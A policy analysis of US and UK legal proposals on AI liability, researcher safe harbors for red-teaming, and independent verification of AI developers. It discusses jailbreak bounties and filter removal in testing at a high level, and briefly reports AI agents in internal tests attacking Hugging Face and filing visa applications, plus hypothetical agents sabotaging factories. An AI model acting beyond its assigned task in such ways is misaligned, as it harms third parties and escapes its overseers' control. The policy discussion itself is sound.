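Outsiders would find more problems in AI systems if they could test them without risking account suspension, a lawsuit or prosecution. Many AI companies' terms of service forbid users to bypass a model's safeguards, which is what red-teaming involves. A company that catches a tester doing so can close the tester's account or sue for breach of contract. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, suspended the film artist Reid Southen's accounts after he showed that its model could produce near-copies of frames from well-known films.

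Researchers who test AI systems also face a criminal risk under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which prohibits accessing a computer without authorization. The Supreme Court read the law more narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), so breaking a website's terms is now less likely to be a crime. But a researcher who opens a new account after a company has closed their old one could still be accused of unauthorized access.

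In 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act over good-faith security research. The policy covers testing for security flaws, but it less clearly covers testing whether a chatbot encourages self-harm or treats job applicants unfairly. It also does not stop a company from suing under the act.

Copyright law prohibits bypassing the technical locks on protected works, and some researchers sought an exemption for studying AI systems. The US Copyright Office declined to recommend one in October 2024, concluding that the researchers' difficulties came mainly from companies' control over their own platforms rather than the prohibition.

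### A safe harbor for researchers

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes a legal safe harbor, in which AI companies promise not to sue researchers who test their systems in good faith and follow their rules for disclosing findings. It also proposes a technical safe harbor, in which companies promise not to close these researchers' accounts for testing. Hundreds of people signed an open letter in support.

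To keep criminals from gaining protection by claiming to be researchers, Longpre and colleagues suggest that companies let a trusted outside body, such as a university, decide who gets protected access. At a minimum, companies would explain suspensions and offer a fair way to appeal. Longpre and colleagues argue that companies' existing researcher programs are no substitute, because the company chooses who takes part and can favor people unlikely to embarrass it.

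These would be private promises, but they could still have legal effect. Liability under computer-misuse law depends on authorization, so a company's permission makes it much harder for anyone to call a test unauthorized. But the promise would not protect a tester from other people's claims, and the company could withdraw it for future tests.

Companies have since taken limited steps to support outside testing. In August 2024 Anthropic offered invited testers up to $15,000 for finding a "universal jailbreak", a technique that defeats a model's safeguards across many topics. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for a universal jailbreak that would get past its safeguards on biological dangers, but it chose the participants and required them to sign confidentiality agreements. Such programs pay for tests of safeguards that the company has chosen to examine. They offer little to researchers who want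 to study something else or publish without permission.

HackerOne, which runs such programs for many companies, published a broader standard in January 2026. A company that adopts its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor agrees to treat good-faith testing as authorized, to take no legal action over it, and to waive terms of service that would forbid it. This comes close to the legal half of what Longpre and colleagues proposed, but it binds only the companies that adopt it.

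A safe harbor for outside testing specifies an activity and lets testers choose the method, so it is unlikely to cause lock-in. This is an advantage over most other safe harbors in this field. Developers would still have the most reason to strengthen safeguards that outsiders can test, such as refusals and output filters.

Outside testers generally cannot reach a model that a company uses only internally. During internal tests, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic's model filed the visa applications. A promise not to sue researchers would not have let anyone examine those systems beforehand. LawAI therefore calls for greater visibility into companies' internal use of AI, mandatory reporting, and the power to investigate serious incidents.

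### Testing whether a model can produce abuse imagery

No company can authorize a tester to create child sexual abuse imagery, because making or possessing it is a crime. American law provides a defense for someone who possesses fewer than three such images and promptly destroys or reports them. This defense is of little use to a tester, who may need to try hundreds of prompts and keep a record of the results.

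Developers instead rely on indirect tests. They can check whether an image model produces adult sexual content and ordinary pictures of children, since a model that can produce both may be able to combine them. Such a test can miss weaknesses that appear only when someone makes the illegal request.

In November 2025 the British government proposed a direct solution in an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill. Ministers would be able to authorize AI developers and child-protection organizations, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to test whether models can generate abuse imagery, extreme pornography, or intimate images made without consent. Testers could then find the problem before a model's release, instead of waiting for illegal images to appear online.

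The proposal leaves the conditions for testing to later regulations, so passing the bill would not be enough for testing to begin. Authorized testers would know in advance that their work was legal, which a general "good faith" defense could not guarantee. But researchers whom ministers had not authorized could still be prosecuted.

Direct testing could also change which safeguards developers choose. Developers can remove sexual content from a model's training data, which weakens its ability to produce abuse imagery, or they can add a filter that blocks such images after the model produces them. Both may look equally effective from outside. A tester with full access could switch the filter off, as users of a publicly released model often can, and see what the model itself can produce.

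The amendment permits testing but does not require it. The NSPCC, a British children's charity, welcomed the change and asked the government to make testing mandatory, because a developer that does not want to know what its model can produce could decline to have it tested.

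## Bills that offer AI developers immunity in exchange for disclosure

Two recent American bills would protect AI developers from lawsuits if they published certain documents about their models. The federal bill covers mistakes in everyday professional work, and the Illinois bill covers catastrophes.

### The RISE Act

U.S. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025*, or RISE Act, on June 12, 2025. It applies when a "learned professional", such as a doctor or lawyer, uses an AI product while serving a client. If an error by the product hurts a patient, for example, the patient can still sue the doctor for malpractice but generally cannot sue the developer.

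The bill defines an error as false, misleading or incomplete output that a reasonable developer could foresee would cause harm, or a failure to do something the product presents itself as able to do. Negligence claims also usually depend on foreseeable harm, so the immunity would cover most mistakes a patient could otherwise sue over. "Developer" includes a company that sells someone else's model under its own brand.

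To qualify, a developer must publish two documents before deploying the product and then maintain them. The first is a model card, a technical description of the product's training data sources, evaluation methods, performance, intended uses, limitations and safeguards against errors. The card must follow industry standards and be at least as rigorous as those of "industry peers", so if the whole industry published cards with little detail, a card with little detail would qualify.

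The second document is a model specification, which contains the instructions that shape the product's behavior. It includes the system prompt, which is text the model receives before a user's question and which the user usually can't see. It also includes any "constitution" or similar document that guided the model's training, and the instructions for people who rate its answers during training. The developer may redact trade secrets that are unrelated to safety, but must justify each redaction in writing. The developer must also tell professionals about the product's known limitations, the ways it fails and the uses it suits.

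A developer has 30 days to update these documents after it deploys a new version or discovers a new and material way the product fails. Under the bill's section on updates, a developer that misses the deadline loses its immunity only if the missed update causes harm after that date. VentureBeat (2025) reported a stricter rule, under which missing the deadline is enough to lose immunity.

Suppose a developer discovers on March 1 that its product sometimes gives adult doses for children. It has until March 31 to update its documents. If a child is hurt on March 20, the developer is still immune. If the developer has published nothing by April 10 and another child is hurt, the family must show that an update would have prevented the injury, which will be difficult if the doctor never read the model card.

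The immunity does not cover recklessness or willful misconduct, and a court might well consider it reckless to leave such a dangerous fault alone. Patients could still sue for fraud or knowing misrepresentation. The bill also does not protect a developer when people use its product outside professional work. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) counts a dozen lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT contributed to harms such as wrongful death and mental distress. The RISE Act would not help OpenAI in any of these cases in which someone used ChatGPT on their own.

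The bill was to take effect on December 1, 2025, but Congress had not passed it by then. PolicySoup's *S. 2081 (119th) Bill Overview* lists it as still before the Senate Commerce Committee. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

### A safer product or a better description

The RISE Act recognizes documentation as the technique that earns developers immunity. Suppose errors by a diagnostic product cause patients $10 million of harm a year, all of which the developer would have to pay for. An improvement costing $2 million a year would halve the harm. Without the act, the improvement is worth buying because it saves the developer $5 million in damages. Under the act, the developer can avoid liability for the full $10 million by publishing the documents, so the improvement saves it nothing more.

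The developer may still make the improvement if doctors will pay for it. Doctors remain liable for their own carelessness, so a product that makes half as many errors is worth more to them. This is probably the best argument for the RISE Act. It depends on the model card, because doctors need a way to tell which product makes fewer errors.

It also relies on doctors paying for enough of the harm. A doctor who reasonably trusted the product was not careless, so the patient may get no compensation from anyone. In the example, the $2 million improvement saves doctors at least as much as it costs only if they would otherwise pay for at least 40% of the harm.

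In the press release *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), Lummis's office argues for predictable standards and for giving professionals the information they need to choose AI tools. According to the bill's findings, uncertainty about liability slows the adoption of useful products. Disclosure could also benefit patients. If a medical product's system prompt instructed it to favor one company's drugs, journalists and rival companies could find out from a public specification.

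Requiring documentation also leaves a developer free to choose its safety techniques, so it creates less lock-in than an exemption for one technique. But the definition of a model specification reflects the current practice of steering models largely through written instructions. A developer that shaped its model's behavior mainly through examples in the training data would have less to publish. The bill could therefore push developers that want both immunity and secrecy toward methods that outsiders find harder to inspect.

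Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, said his team had advised Lummis's office and "tentatively" endorsed the bill. VentureBeat describes his three reservations. The first is that a company can accept liability and keep its specification secret. Any voluntary safe harbor lets companies opt out, but this is a particular problem for disclosure because the companies with the most to hide have the most reason to do so.

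Kokotajlo also worried that 30 days could be too long in a crisis, and that companies would redact too much. He suggested making them explain why each redaction serves the public interest. The bill requires them to explain only why the redacted information is a trade secret, and they make the first judgment about whether it relates to safety.

Disclosure can also create risks. VentureBeat points out that published prompts and known failures would help attackers as well as doctors. The redaction rule makes this worse because it has no exception for information that is dangerous to publish but isn't a trade secret.

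### Illinois SB 3444

Illinois State Senator Bill Cunningham filed SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, on February 4, 2026. It covers developers of "frontier models", which it defines as models that took more than 10²⁶ computational operations or over $100 million of computing to train. A developer would not be liable for "critical harms" if it did not cause them intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report.

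Under the bill, a critical harm must kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or cause at least $1 billion in property damage. It must also result from either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model that acts without meaningful human intervention and does something that would be a crime if a person did it. Weapons development therefore counts only if the resulting harm meets the casualty or damage threshold, although Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) describes it as a critical harm in itself.

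This threshold gives victims of larger disasters fewer rights. If an AI agent acting alone sabotaged factories and caused $900 million of damage, the owners could sue the developer under ordinary law. But if it caused $1.1 billion of damage, they could recover nothing from a developer that met the bill's conditions. A $1 billion cap on liability would have let them recover most of that amount. One of the private governance proposals described earlier instead protected developers only from smaller claims.

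The protocol must summarize the developer's testing, the thresholds at which it considers a model dangerous, its safeguards and its cybersecurity. The developer chooses all of these. For example, the developer must state whether it will use outside assessors, but it doesn't have to use them. The transparency report, due when the model is released, summarizes the test results and what the developer did about any risks. Developers can redact trade secrets, proprietary information and security details from both documents, and unlike under the RISE Act, they don't have to justify each redaction.

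A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by agreeing to follow the safety requirements in the EU's code of practice for AI, or by giving a federal agency access to its models for evaluation. The second option would involve some testing, but the developer would keep its immunity whatever the agency found.

### Promises that a developer can keep

Besides documentation, SB 3444 requires a developer seeking immunity to have followed its protocol before releasing the model. This gives developers a reason to do the safety work they promised, but also to promise little.

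Suppose one developer promises "appropriate testing" for biological risks and has two employees spend a week on it. A second promises 500 hours of testing by outside biologists and stops at 450 to meet a release date. The second developer has done much more to find dangers, but it may lose its immunity while the first keeps it. The condition also applies only until release. A developer must describe how it will monitor a released model for critical harm, but it can cut that monitoring later without breaking the condition.

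Customers are also less likely to reward safety here than under the RISE Act. A doctor benefits directly from a diagnostic product that makes fewer errors. But a company choosing an AI model to write its marketing emails gains almost nothing from a lower chance that someone else will use the same model to make a biological weapon. Most of the people such a weapon might kill aren't the developer's customers, so they can't influence the developer's choices through what they buy.

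The bill would remove liability for ordinary carelessness, so developers would have less reason to do extra testing to avoid damages claims. They would still have reasons to prevent a catastrophe, because they would be liable if they acted recklessly and a disaster could destroy their business even without a lawsuit.

### How OpenAI's position changed

In April 2026, OpenAI supported SB 3444. OpenAI spokesperson Jamie Radice said the approach would reduce serious risks while letting people and businesses in Illinois use the technology. Caitlin Niedermeyer, who testified for the company, warned against inconsistent state rules. The bill would have stopped applying if the federal government adopted overlapping requirements.

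Anthropic opposed it. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic's Cesar Fernandez said that transparency legislation should not provide a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability".

By May, OpenAI had disavowed the immunity. Capitol Fax's *It's just a bill* (2026) quotes Niedermeyer's written testimony: "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444". She said OpenAI had backed the bill because it contributed to a coordinated approach to safety, and had said nothing about the safe harbor. That distinction is hard to maintain, because the bill required the protocol and the report only as conditions of immunity. Without the safe harbor, a developer would have had almost no reason to publish either.

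SB 3444 never left committee. The Illinois General Assembly's history of the bill, *SB3444* (2026), lists four deadlines before the Senate returned it to the Assignments Committee on May 22. On July 6, the governor instead signed SB 315, which requires outside audits of large developers and had the endorsement of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026).

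### Proposals to make developers pay more often

Other proposals would increase developers' liability. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, published a model bill for state legislatures, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*. It would declare frontier AI development an abnormally dangerous activity, a category that courts have traditionally applied to work such as blasting. Developers would be strictly liable for catastrophic harm, whatever precautions they had taken.

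The size thresholds are close to those in SB 3444: 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, more than $1 billion in property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The table shows how both bills would apply to invented disasters, assuming that the developer published the documents SB 3444 requires and was not reckless, and that a court finds the model caused the harm.

| Disaster | SB 3444 | Model bill |
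|---|---|---|
| A terrorist uses a model's help to make a chemical weapon that kills 20 people | Ordinary law | Ordinary law |
| The same weapon kills 150 people | No liability | Strict liability |
| An agent acting alone sabotages factories, causing $1.2 billion of damage | No liability | Strict liability |
| A model's faulty advice to doctors leads to 300 deaths in a year | Ordinary law | Strict liability |

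The institute's summary, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), argues that reasonable care cannot remove the danger and that victims cannot prove negligence when the evidence is inside a developer's lab. Strict liability also does not require the law to choose which technique to recognize, because the developer benefits from anything that prevents harm.

The judgment-proof problem would remain, because a large enough catastrophe could cost more than any developer can pay, and the model bill does not require insurance. Strict liability could also discourage useful work. A developer that released its model's weights for anyone to download would be liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophes from any version of the model, even though it could not control what others did with the model.

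On October 7, 2026, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, which concerns harm by AI agents. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that it would hold developers responsible even if they had taken reasonable care.

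A less strict bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable for failing to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reports that the liability would be criminal as well as civil.

### What a shield is worth

The value of immunity depends on what a developer would otherwise have to pay, which American law has not settled. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wants AI companies to be liable for what they build, but he and former White House AI adviser David Sacks favor using existing law. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts applying existing law are unlikely to impose strict liability if they see AI as socially useful. Injured people would then have to prove negligence, which is difficult while standards of reasonable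 care for AI are still emerging.

According to Stanciuc, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warns that existing law may leave nobody liable when an AI agent does something that would be a crime for a human. SB 3444 offered immunity for large harms of this kind. If Weil is right, that part of the immunity would add little protection for developers today, but a great deal under a rule like the CLAIM Act's.

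Suppose a product causes $100 million of harm a year, and immunity requires the developer to publish its specification. Publication costs the developer $15 million, mostly because rivals copy the design. Victims can prove their case for only a tenth of the harm under negligence, but they recover nine-tenths under strict liability.

| | No liability | Negligence | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|
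| Damages without immunity | $0 | $10m | $90m |
| Net gain from publishing | −$15m | −$5m | $75m |
| Damages saved by halving the harm, without immunity | $0 | $5m | $45m |

Under negligence, the developer keeps its specification secret and accepts liability, as Kokotajlo feared, but under strict liability it publishes the specification to gain immunity. Publishing informs the public, but immunity removes the developer's $45 million incentive to halve the harm. As in the earlier example of techniques A and B, stronger liability makes the recognized technique, here a description of the product, more attractive.

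Reducing liability instead of eliminating it could preserve some of the developer's incentive to reduce harm. If publishing removed only half of the damages under strict liability, the developer would save $45 million at a cost of $15 million, so it would still publish. Halving the harm would then save it another $22.5 million. Neither the RISE Act nor SB 3444 uses a partial reduction.

The two sides' proposals could also conflict directly. The RISE Act overrides state claims that fall within its immunity, so a state that adopted strict liability could not apply it to most professional errors by a developer that had published its documents. SB 3444 would have had less reach because an Illinois law cannot reliably stop people in other states from suing under their own states' laws, and a catastrophe large enough to qualify would probably have victims in several states.

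Developers may want immunity even before they know which liability rule will apply. The RISE Act requires publication before deployment, so a developer could not wait for a disaster and a court ruling before deciding whether to publish. In the example, publishing becomes worthwhile once the developer thinks there is more than about a 6% chance that strict liability will replace negligence. Even if proposals such as the CLAIM Act never become law, they could therefore make a disclosure bill more attractive to developers.

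## Protection in exchange for independent verification: California's SB 813 and the bills like it

The RISE Act and SB 3444 offered immunity mainly to developers that described their own safety work. Other bills reward a developer only after an outside expert has checked that work.

The idea draws on "regulatory markets", which the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, proposed for AI in 2019. Under their plan, the government sets a goal, such as a maximum crash rate for self-driving cars, and licenses private regulators to achieve it. Every car company must hire one of these regulators but can choose which. The regulators compete for customers and decide which tests and safeguards to require. The government checks their results and can revoke the license of any that misses the goal.

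This division of labor is meant to avoid locking in particular safety techniques. The legislature never has to name one, and a private regulator that finds a better test can adopt it without a new law.

Hadfield and Clark wanted to make participation compulsory, but AI policy analyst Dean Ball made it voluntary in the private governance framework described earlier, and offered developers protection from claims over users' misuse to encourage them to join. Fathom, a nonprofit, promoted a similar exchange to state legislators. According to Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025), a company could have an independent verification organization (IVO) certify it in a risk area, such as children's safety, in return for some protection from liability.

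### How SB 813 lost its liability protection

Fathom's first bill was California's SB 813, by State Senator Jerry McNerney. The March 2025 version required the attorney general to designate private bodies, for three years at a time, to certify AI models and applications. Anyone sued over an injury or property damage caused by a certified model or application would have an affirmative defense, except in cases of intentional misconduct.

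The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis for an April 2025 hearing, *SB 813 (McNerney)*, describes the bill's protection as near-total immunity. It gives the example of a company that buys certified software for its self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. If a car killed a pedestrian, the family could recover nothing from the company or the developer. The company would also have a reason not to look for dangers, because ignorance would help it argue that it had not caused the harm intentionally.

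Lawyers and industry groups both opposed the bill. Consumer Attorneys of California argued that a developer certified under good standards could already cite its certification in its defense in court, and that certification under poor standards should not block a claim. The California Chamber of Commerce found terms such as "heightened care" too vague, and TechNet, a technology trade association, preferred to rely on established standards bodies.

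McNerney agreed to replace the defense with a rebuttable presumption that the developer had used reasonable care. According to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), a plaintiff could overcome the presumption by introducing admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it.

This change removed most of the developer's benefit. In a negligence case, the plaintiff already has to prove that the developer was careless, and evidence strong enough to prove that would usually also overcome the presumption. A presumption of reasonable care also doesn't protect the developer against a strict liability claim.

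In October 2025, Fathom's co-founder Andrew Freedman told Axios that the bill's next version would change the type of legal protection. Instead, the amendments of January 5, 2026 removed the protection. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) describes the new plan, in which a state commission would designate IVOs, but gives no reason for dropping the presumption. The objections from 2025 are the most likely explanation, since Consumer Attorneys and several consumer groups still opposed the bill. TechNet also remained opposed, now complaining that the plan "lacks clear incentives".

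Legislators removed more of the bill that summer. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) describes a version in which the commission would write two levels of standards, one for complying with state law and one for developers that substantially exceeded it. That version could take effect only if the legislature also passed AB 1405, a companion bill creating a registry of AI auditors. The final text omits the commission, the two levels of standards and the link to AB 1405. LegiScan's *CA SB813* records that the bill passed on August 30, 67 to 6 in the Assembly and 39 to 0 in the Senate. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 9, 2026.

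### What the signed act offers developers

The act, as published in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), gives California's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to set the application process and criteria for auditors who want to become IVOs. The act does not require developers to hire an IVO.

The bill now has only one sentence about developers' liability for harm. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that the system was audited under a standard identified through the act is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". The Assembly committee added it in July in response to comments on the bill.

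The sentence gives developers little beyond the credit that most American courts already allow for meeting a safety standard. It also covers any audit, whether or not the system did well. An injured person could use the same audit to show that the developer ignored a warning. In effect, the legislature adopted the position that Consumer Attorneys had taken in 2025.

A developer therefore needs some other reason to pay for verification. The Judiciary Committee had suggested that the trust of customers and government buyers might be enough. Nobody can test this until the agency has designated IVOs and developers have had time to decide whether to hire them.

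The 2025 versions also let the attorney general revoke a designation if new technology had made the certifying body's methods obsolete. The signed act drops this explicit protection. When the agency suspends an IVO, it must consider conflicts of interest, misrepresentations, cybersecurity lapses and several other failings, but obsolete methods are not on the list. The agency must still review its criteria regularly in light of new technology. Developers would also be less locked in to an outdated IVO, because the act offers so little legal protection that they would lose almost none by switching to a better one.

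### Ohio's bill keeps the reward

The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 628*, as introduced in the 2025–2026 session, offers much more. If a licensed IVO has verified an AI system, a court must presume that the defendant is not liable for injuries or property damage the system causes. The injured person can overcome this only by proving that the defendant did something on a short list, and that this caused the injury. The list consists of:

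- intentional, willful or reckless misconduct
- misleading the IVO to obtain verification
- breaking a promise to the IVO or a condition of the verification
- failing to tell the IVO about newly identified risks or other required information
- failing to make a correction that the IVO prescribed

The proof must be "clear and convincing", a higher standard than the usual civil one, which requires only that a claim be more likely true than not.

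Suppose a developer sells AI software that controls home boilers, and an IVO has verified it for fire risk. The developer misses a fault that a competent engineer would have caught, and a house burns down. The family sues for negligence.

| Rule | Legal effect of verification | The family's claim |
|---|---|---|
| SB 813, March 2025 | Affirmative defense | Fails, because the carelessness was not intentional |
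| SB 813, May 2025 | Presumption of reasonable care | Continues once the family offers an engineer's testimony |
| SB 813, as signed | The audit is evidence | Continues |
| Ohio HB 628 | Presumption against liability | Probably fails, because ordinary carelessness is not on the list |

California's and Ohio's presumptions have the same legal form, but one gives developers almost no protection and the other gives them close to immunity.

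Ohio's protection is narrower in that it covers only the risks that the IVO is licensed to verify and has verified. If the boiler had poisoned the family with carbon monoxide instead, a developer with verification only for fire risk would face ordinary law. Developers would therefore have a reason to seek verification for several risks, starting with those most likely to lead to lawsuits.

The bill leaves the choice of technique open. An applicant for an IVO license proposes which risks it will verify, what level of risk is acceptable, and how it will measure whether systems stay within that level. Once licensed, it can change its tests or requirements as soon as it notifies the attorney general, who then has six months to object. By comparison, the standard for assessing contaminated land went eight years between versions.

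But freedom to choose a technique does not give a developer a reason to exceed the IVO's target. The firm in the earlier example faces a possible $100 million accident, and technique A costs $1 million and leaves a 5% chance of one. Suppose technique B now costs $1.5 million and leaves a 3% chance. Under full liability, the firm prefers B because its expected total cost is $4.5 million, compared with $6 million for A. If an IVO instead accepts any technique that reduces the chance to 5%, and verification removes 90% of the firm's liability, the expected total cost to the firm is $1.5 million for A and $1.8 million for B. The firm then chooses A, and expected harm to the public rises from $3 million to $5 million.

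An IVO could prevent this by setting its target at 3%. The result depends on how strict the IVOs are and whether the attorney general can recognize a target that is too lenient.

### Laws that require verification

A law can require verification without offering a reward for it, as Illinois's SB 315 does. The act requires companies that develop large AI models and have annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the act, describes any important deviations, and assesses the developer's internal controls.

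In Congress, Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925) in July 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A company with efficient training methods could stay below that threshold. The financial thresholds in the table cover the previous three years.

| Law | Developers | How often | What the outsider judges |
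|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Over $500 million in annual revenue | Yearly | Whether the developer complied with the act |
| FRONTIER Act, large developers | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent on AI | Yearly | Whether the developer followed its own framework |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion spent on AI | At least every six months | Whether the framework and safeguards are adequate |

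The difference between compliance and adequacy matters because developers write their own frameworks. An auditor who checks only compliance can give a perfect report to a developer that promised very little. SB 3444 had the same weakness. Under the FRONTIER Act, a licensed IVO would have to tell a very large developer if its promises were too weak.

The IVO would recommend corrections, and the developer would have 14 days to say what it had done or intended to do about them. The IVO would then give its opinion of that response. Later regulations would define when a correction is mandatory. If the IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model.

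The government's goal in this bill is surprisingly loose. A developer's safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would bring $500 billion in benefits but has a 1% chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe, an expected loss of $100 billion. The model would pass even if the developer refused to buy a $1 billion safeguard that would halve the risk, preventing an expected $50 billion of harm.

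Negligence law can cover this gap, because a court may well find it careless to refuse such a cheap precaution. The FRONTIER Act leaves that possibility open because it gives developers no defense for passing an assessment and preserves generally applicable state laws that do not target AI developers, which should include ordinary negligence law.

The bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency, outside auditing or incident reporting for catastrophic risks. This would probably block Illinois's audit requirement and much of California's SB 53, though a court might have to decide whether "new" includes laws already in force. SB 813 would probably survive because it requires nothing of developers, and so would Ohio's presumption. A state law that made AI developers strictly liable for catastrophes would not count as generally applicable,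 but it might survive anyway because liability for harm is not one of the three subjects.

### A safe harbor for the verifiers

The FRONTIER Act still contains a safe harbor, but it protects IVOs instead of developers. A licensed IVO would be immune from claims over any catastrophe involving a model it had assessed. The only exception would be for deaths and serious physical injuries caused by the IVO's willful misconduct, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. An IVO that followed the act and the regulations could not, as a matter of law, have committed willful misconduct.

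If an IVO deliberately hid a dangerous flaw and the model then destroyed $2 billion of factory equipment without hurting anyone, the factory owners could still sue the developer but not the IVO, because the exception does not cover property damage.

The case for some protection is reasonable. An assessment firm might earn a few million dollars from a contract and face billions in claims after one mistake, and few firms would enter the business on those terms. The firm could not pay such claims anyway, so victims would lose little if it were protected from them. But the bill removes liability for mistakes of every size within its scope. A cap on liability would have kept some financial pressure on IVOs to be careful without threatening to bankrupt them.

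The bill pressures IVOs mainly through the threat of losing their licenses. The Commerce Department must revoke an IVO's license if the models the IVO verified do not achieve acceptable risk mitigation. The IVO can keep its license by showing that it identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer failed to make. This exception gives IVOs a reason to report problems, and perhaps to report too many.

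### Anthropic's alternative

Anthropic has supported mandatory outside evaluation but has proposed less government control over the evaluators. According to the Assembly committee, a framework the company published in June 2026 would require developers to hire independent evaluators and let those evaluators publish their criticisms. It also suggested exploring a licensing system and paying evaluators through government grants or a shared fund.

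In October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the draft would not require evaluators to have a license, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could order a model blocked before going to court, and the developer would generally have to wait for a final order before challenging the decision in court. Safety advocates called Anthropic's draft weaker, and the company said it would rewrite a passage overriding some state laws.

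Without licenses, new evaluators could start work sooner, and a regulator could not push them all toward one approved method. But the government would lose its simplest way to remove careless or outdated evaluators.

### Whether verifiers would compete to be lenient

The Judiciary Committee warned that certifying bodies competing for business would have a reason to lower their standards, creating a "race to the bottom". A developer wants a certificate at the lowest cost, and an IVO that refuses to certify its customers may lose them.

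Good experimental evidence for this concern comes from another field. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) studied environmental auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own auditors. These auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their measurements. The auditors reported more honestly, and the factories reduced their pollution.

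The American laws and bills adopt only a small part of this solution. SB 813 allows an IVO to accept payment from the developer it assesses if the payment does not depend on the result. The FRONTIER Act has the same rule for its yearly compliance audits. This rule prevents the crudest kind of bribe, but the developer still chooses the verifier and can hire a more lenient one next time. None of the measures assigns verifiers at random. The shared fund in Anthropic's June framework comes closest to the payment system in Gujarat.

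Supporters of verification can reply that a lenient IVO risks its license. Ohio's bill makes this threat unusually strong by requiring the attorney general to revoke an IVO's license if a system it verified causes a material harm of the kind the IVO was supposed to prevent, though the attorney general may first give the IVO a chance to fix the problem. The presumption also appears to require that the IVO still have its license when the injury happens. If so, developers would lose their protection when their IVO lost its license, which would give them a reason to avoid a careless one. The attorney general would also have a reason to hesitate, since one revocation could remove protection from dozens of companies.

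The threat works better for frequent harms than for rare ones. A state can count boiler fires and compare IVOs within a year or two. But suppose one IVO's lenient methods leave a 1% yearly chance of a catastrophe, while a stricter rival's leave 0.1%. After five years, the lenient IVO would still have about a 95% chance of a clean record, compared with 99.5% for the strict one. A regulator could not tell them apart by their results, so it would have to judge their methods, a task that regulatory markets were supposed to leave to private experts.

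### Too few verifiers, and too few methods

Competition among certifying bodies can't cause much of a race to the bottom if very few organizations are able to compete. Fathom, the sponsor of SB 813, estimated in 2025 that only a handful of organizations had the expertise to become certifying bodies under the bill. It included itself in that group, so it stood to gain if the bill passed. Four business groups, in a letter quoted by the Assembly committee, described the field of AI auditing as "virtually non-existent", with no comprehensive standards for audits or for auditors' conduct.

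The business groups offered this as a reason not to require audits yet. But auditing firms may not invest in the necessary staff until a law gives them customers. To address this problem, the FRONTIER Act would not require very large developers to hire an IVO until a year after the first IVO with spare capacity is licensed. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, would also report every year on the number of IVOs, their capacity and their independence from AI companies.

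However, a single IVO would be enough to start the one-year period. If no others appeared, every very large developer would have to use it, and the government would find it very hard to revoke its license. Its tests would also become the only ones that mattered, so a private body would create the same problem as a legislature that names one technique.

The pressure toward a common method would continue even with several IVOs. Verifiers that use similar tests are easier to compare and to defend after an accident, and SB 813 requires California's agency to align its criteria with existing auditing standards where practicable. TechNet wants more uniformity because it fears that states will adopt incompatible versions of best practice. The Reason Foundation's *California's Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety*, by contrast, warns legislators against deciding too early which rules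 should exist and who should certify companies.

The FRONTIER Act requires each license applicant to explain how its methods will "keep pace with technological and organizational changes" in AI development. It also requires the government to revoke a license when the "evolution of technology renders the IVO's methods obsolete" for verifying that a developer has reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. Ohio's bill has a similar rule.

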